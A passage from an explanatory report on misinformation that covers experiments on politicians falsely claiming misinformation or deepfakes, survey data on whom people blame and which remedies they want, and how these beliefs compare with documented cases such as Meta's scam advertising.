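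It is less clear that the dividend depends on AI, or even on public worry about misinformation. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. Claiming misinformation produced 0.10 SD more support than apologising, but only 0.06 SD more than a plain denial, and the latter difference could easily be due to chance. A plain denial, which politicians used long before deepfakes, may work almost as well.

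Most of the experiments found no significant change in belief in the scandal, so some people may have given more support to a politician they still thought was guilty, perhaps because they liked to see someone stand up to the press. Belief did fall, from 44% to about 35%, when the researchers asked a clearer question about whether the politician "really said" the words. A single claim did not reduce trust in the media compared with saying nothing, though trust was already low.

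These experiments show that a politician could gain, but not that any real politician has. Participants answered right after reading one reply, with no journalist to contradict it and no time for the effect to fade. The same researchers found in separate work that a fact-check can eliminate the benefit. People other than the accused can also exploit doubt. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped provoke a failed coup attempt.

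### Whom people blame

People most often blame influencers and politicians. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 markets, 47% named online influencers as a major threat for spreading false or misleading information, and the same share named politicians in their own country (GIJN, *2025 Reuters Institute Digital News Report*, 2025). News media and journalists followed at 32%.

In 2026, the Reuters Institute asked almost 53,000 people in 26 markets how influential six groups were on news coverage in their country:

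| Group | Share who considered it influential |
|---|---|
| Media owners and parent companies | 70% |
| Government and politicians | 70% |
| Advertisers | 59% |
| Experts | 57% |
| Activists and organised crime | 44–50% each |

GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026) described these groups as having "undue influence", but the question asked only how influential they were. The difference matters most for experts, because people who welcome doctors' influence on health reporting and people who resent it could both answer "influential". The Reuters Institute itself treats a lack of expert influence as the warning sign. Few people would probably approve of organised crime influencing the news, so a share of at least 44% is striking. Influence on the news also covers more than misinformation, since an owner can slant coverage by choosing which true stories to run.

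People seem to blame the media in general more than the outlets they know. Between 2025 and 2026, overall trust in news fell by 9 points in Ireland, while trust in individual Irish outlets fell by at most 3 points. In the Philippines, overall trust fell by 10 points, while changes for individual outlets ranged from a 4-point fall to a 3-point rise. The Reuters Institute thinks worry about the information environment as a whole is a more likely cause than anything particular outlets did. Social media may have contributed by showing people more news from sources they distrust, which may lower their opinion of news in general.

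British attitudes to parties and platforms are even harsher. In a March 2026 YouGov poll published by Full Fact (2026), only 9% of respondents trusted political parties to provide accurate and reliable information, and 8% trusted social media platforms. AI tools were trusted by 20%, more than twice the share for either.

This distrust may hurt politicians as a group, even if a few of them benefit from falsehoods. Of the people in the poll who were concerned about political misinformation, 48% said it had affected their trust in political institutions, and 27% said it had affected how likely they were to vote. These are people's own explanations of their behaviour, and someone who stopped voting from lack of interest may blame misinformation instead. Americans have doubts about government as well as campaigning, and AP-NORC found that 40% thought policymakers rarely or never based their decisions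 on facts.

### Whom people want to act

Many Europeans want established institutions to check AI content. The Vodafone Institute, a telecommunications company's think tank, surveyed 12,086 voters in 12 European countries in spring 2025. According to Heise's *Europeans*, 45% considered checks by traditional media especially important for the future, and 43% saw promise in tools that look for signs of AI content. State regulation was also among the most popular answers. Fewer people had confidence in social media companies' own recognition software (35%) or in media-literate users (31%).

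Preferences varied considerably with age. Among people over 64, 56% favoured checks by traditional media and 49% favoured state regulation, while half of those aged 18–24 preferred AI detectors. Only 14% of all respondents had ever used a detector, which means that much of the confidence in detectors did not come from experience. Even British fact-checkers often could not tell whether AI was involved.

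The preference for institutions over individual skill may partly reflect doubts about other people's ability to resist fake news. In the same survey, 39% saw a high risk that fake news would manipulate others, but only 18% saw a high risk for themselves.

Most respondents also supported specific rules: 65% wanted labels on AI-made content, 59% wanted fact-checking and 58% wanted national supervisory authorities. Support for fact-checking was lower among people with little formal education (47%) than among the highly educated (65%). In Britain, 66% told YouGov that the government was doing too little about AI-generated misinformation, and 9% thought it was doing the right amount. Few people in Britain trust political parties, but people can distrust what parties say and still want an independent regulator.

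People also tend to turn to established sources when they check a suspicious claim themselves. GIJN reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 38% said they would go to a news source they trusted, 25% to a fact-checking website and 9% to an AI chatbot.

### How these beliefs compare with the cases

When a 2025 survey asked who threatened to spread falsehoods, the most common answers were influencers and politicians, but the best-documented gains went to Meta and to criminals. This doesn't make the public wrong, because the survey didn't ask who profited. A politician who sincerely repeats a false rumour about a vaccine could do great damage and gain nothing. Influencers and politicians are also well known, whereas people can rarely name a fraudulent advertiser.

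Experiments give some support to the suspicion of politicians, since politicians can raise their standing by falsely calling reports misinformation. The belief that advertisers influence the news is harder to compare with the Meta case, because people who hold it may be thinking of a newspaper that avoids criticizing a car manufacturer that advertises in it, while Meta's scam advertisers were paying to reach victims.

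The most popular remedy, labelling AI-made content, would have done little in any of these cases. An AI label would not have warned Lavery about a stolen account or stopped Meta from selling ads to suspected fraudsters. The Californian board could have learned from a label that a program had written the comments, but not whether residents agreed with them. It could have found that out by contacting a random sample of the people named. A label also can't expose a politician who calls a genuine recording fake.

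The cases give more reason to rely on journalists and regulators. Reuters obtained Meta's internal documents, and the Los Angeles Times used public records requests to trace the comments. According to a November 2024 Meta document, the company's leaders had decided to do more to vet advertisers only in response to impending regulatory action. Stone denied that this was company policy. But the plan executives presented to Zuckerberg the month before would have focused on countries where they feared regulators would act soon, so users in a country with a weak regulator could expect less protection from the same scams.
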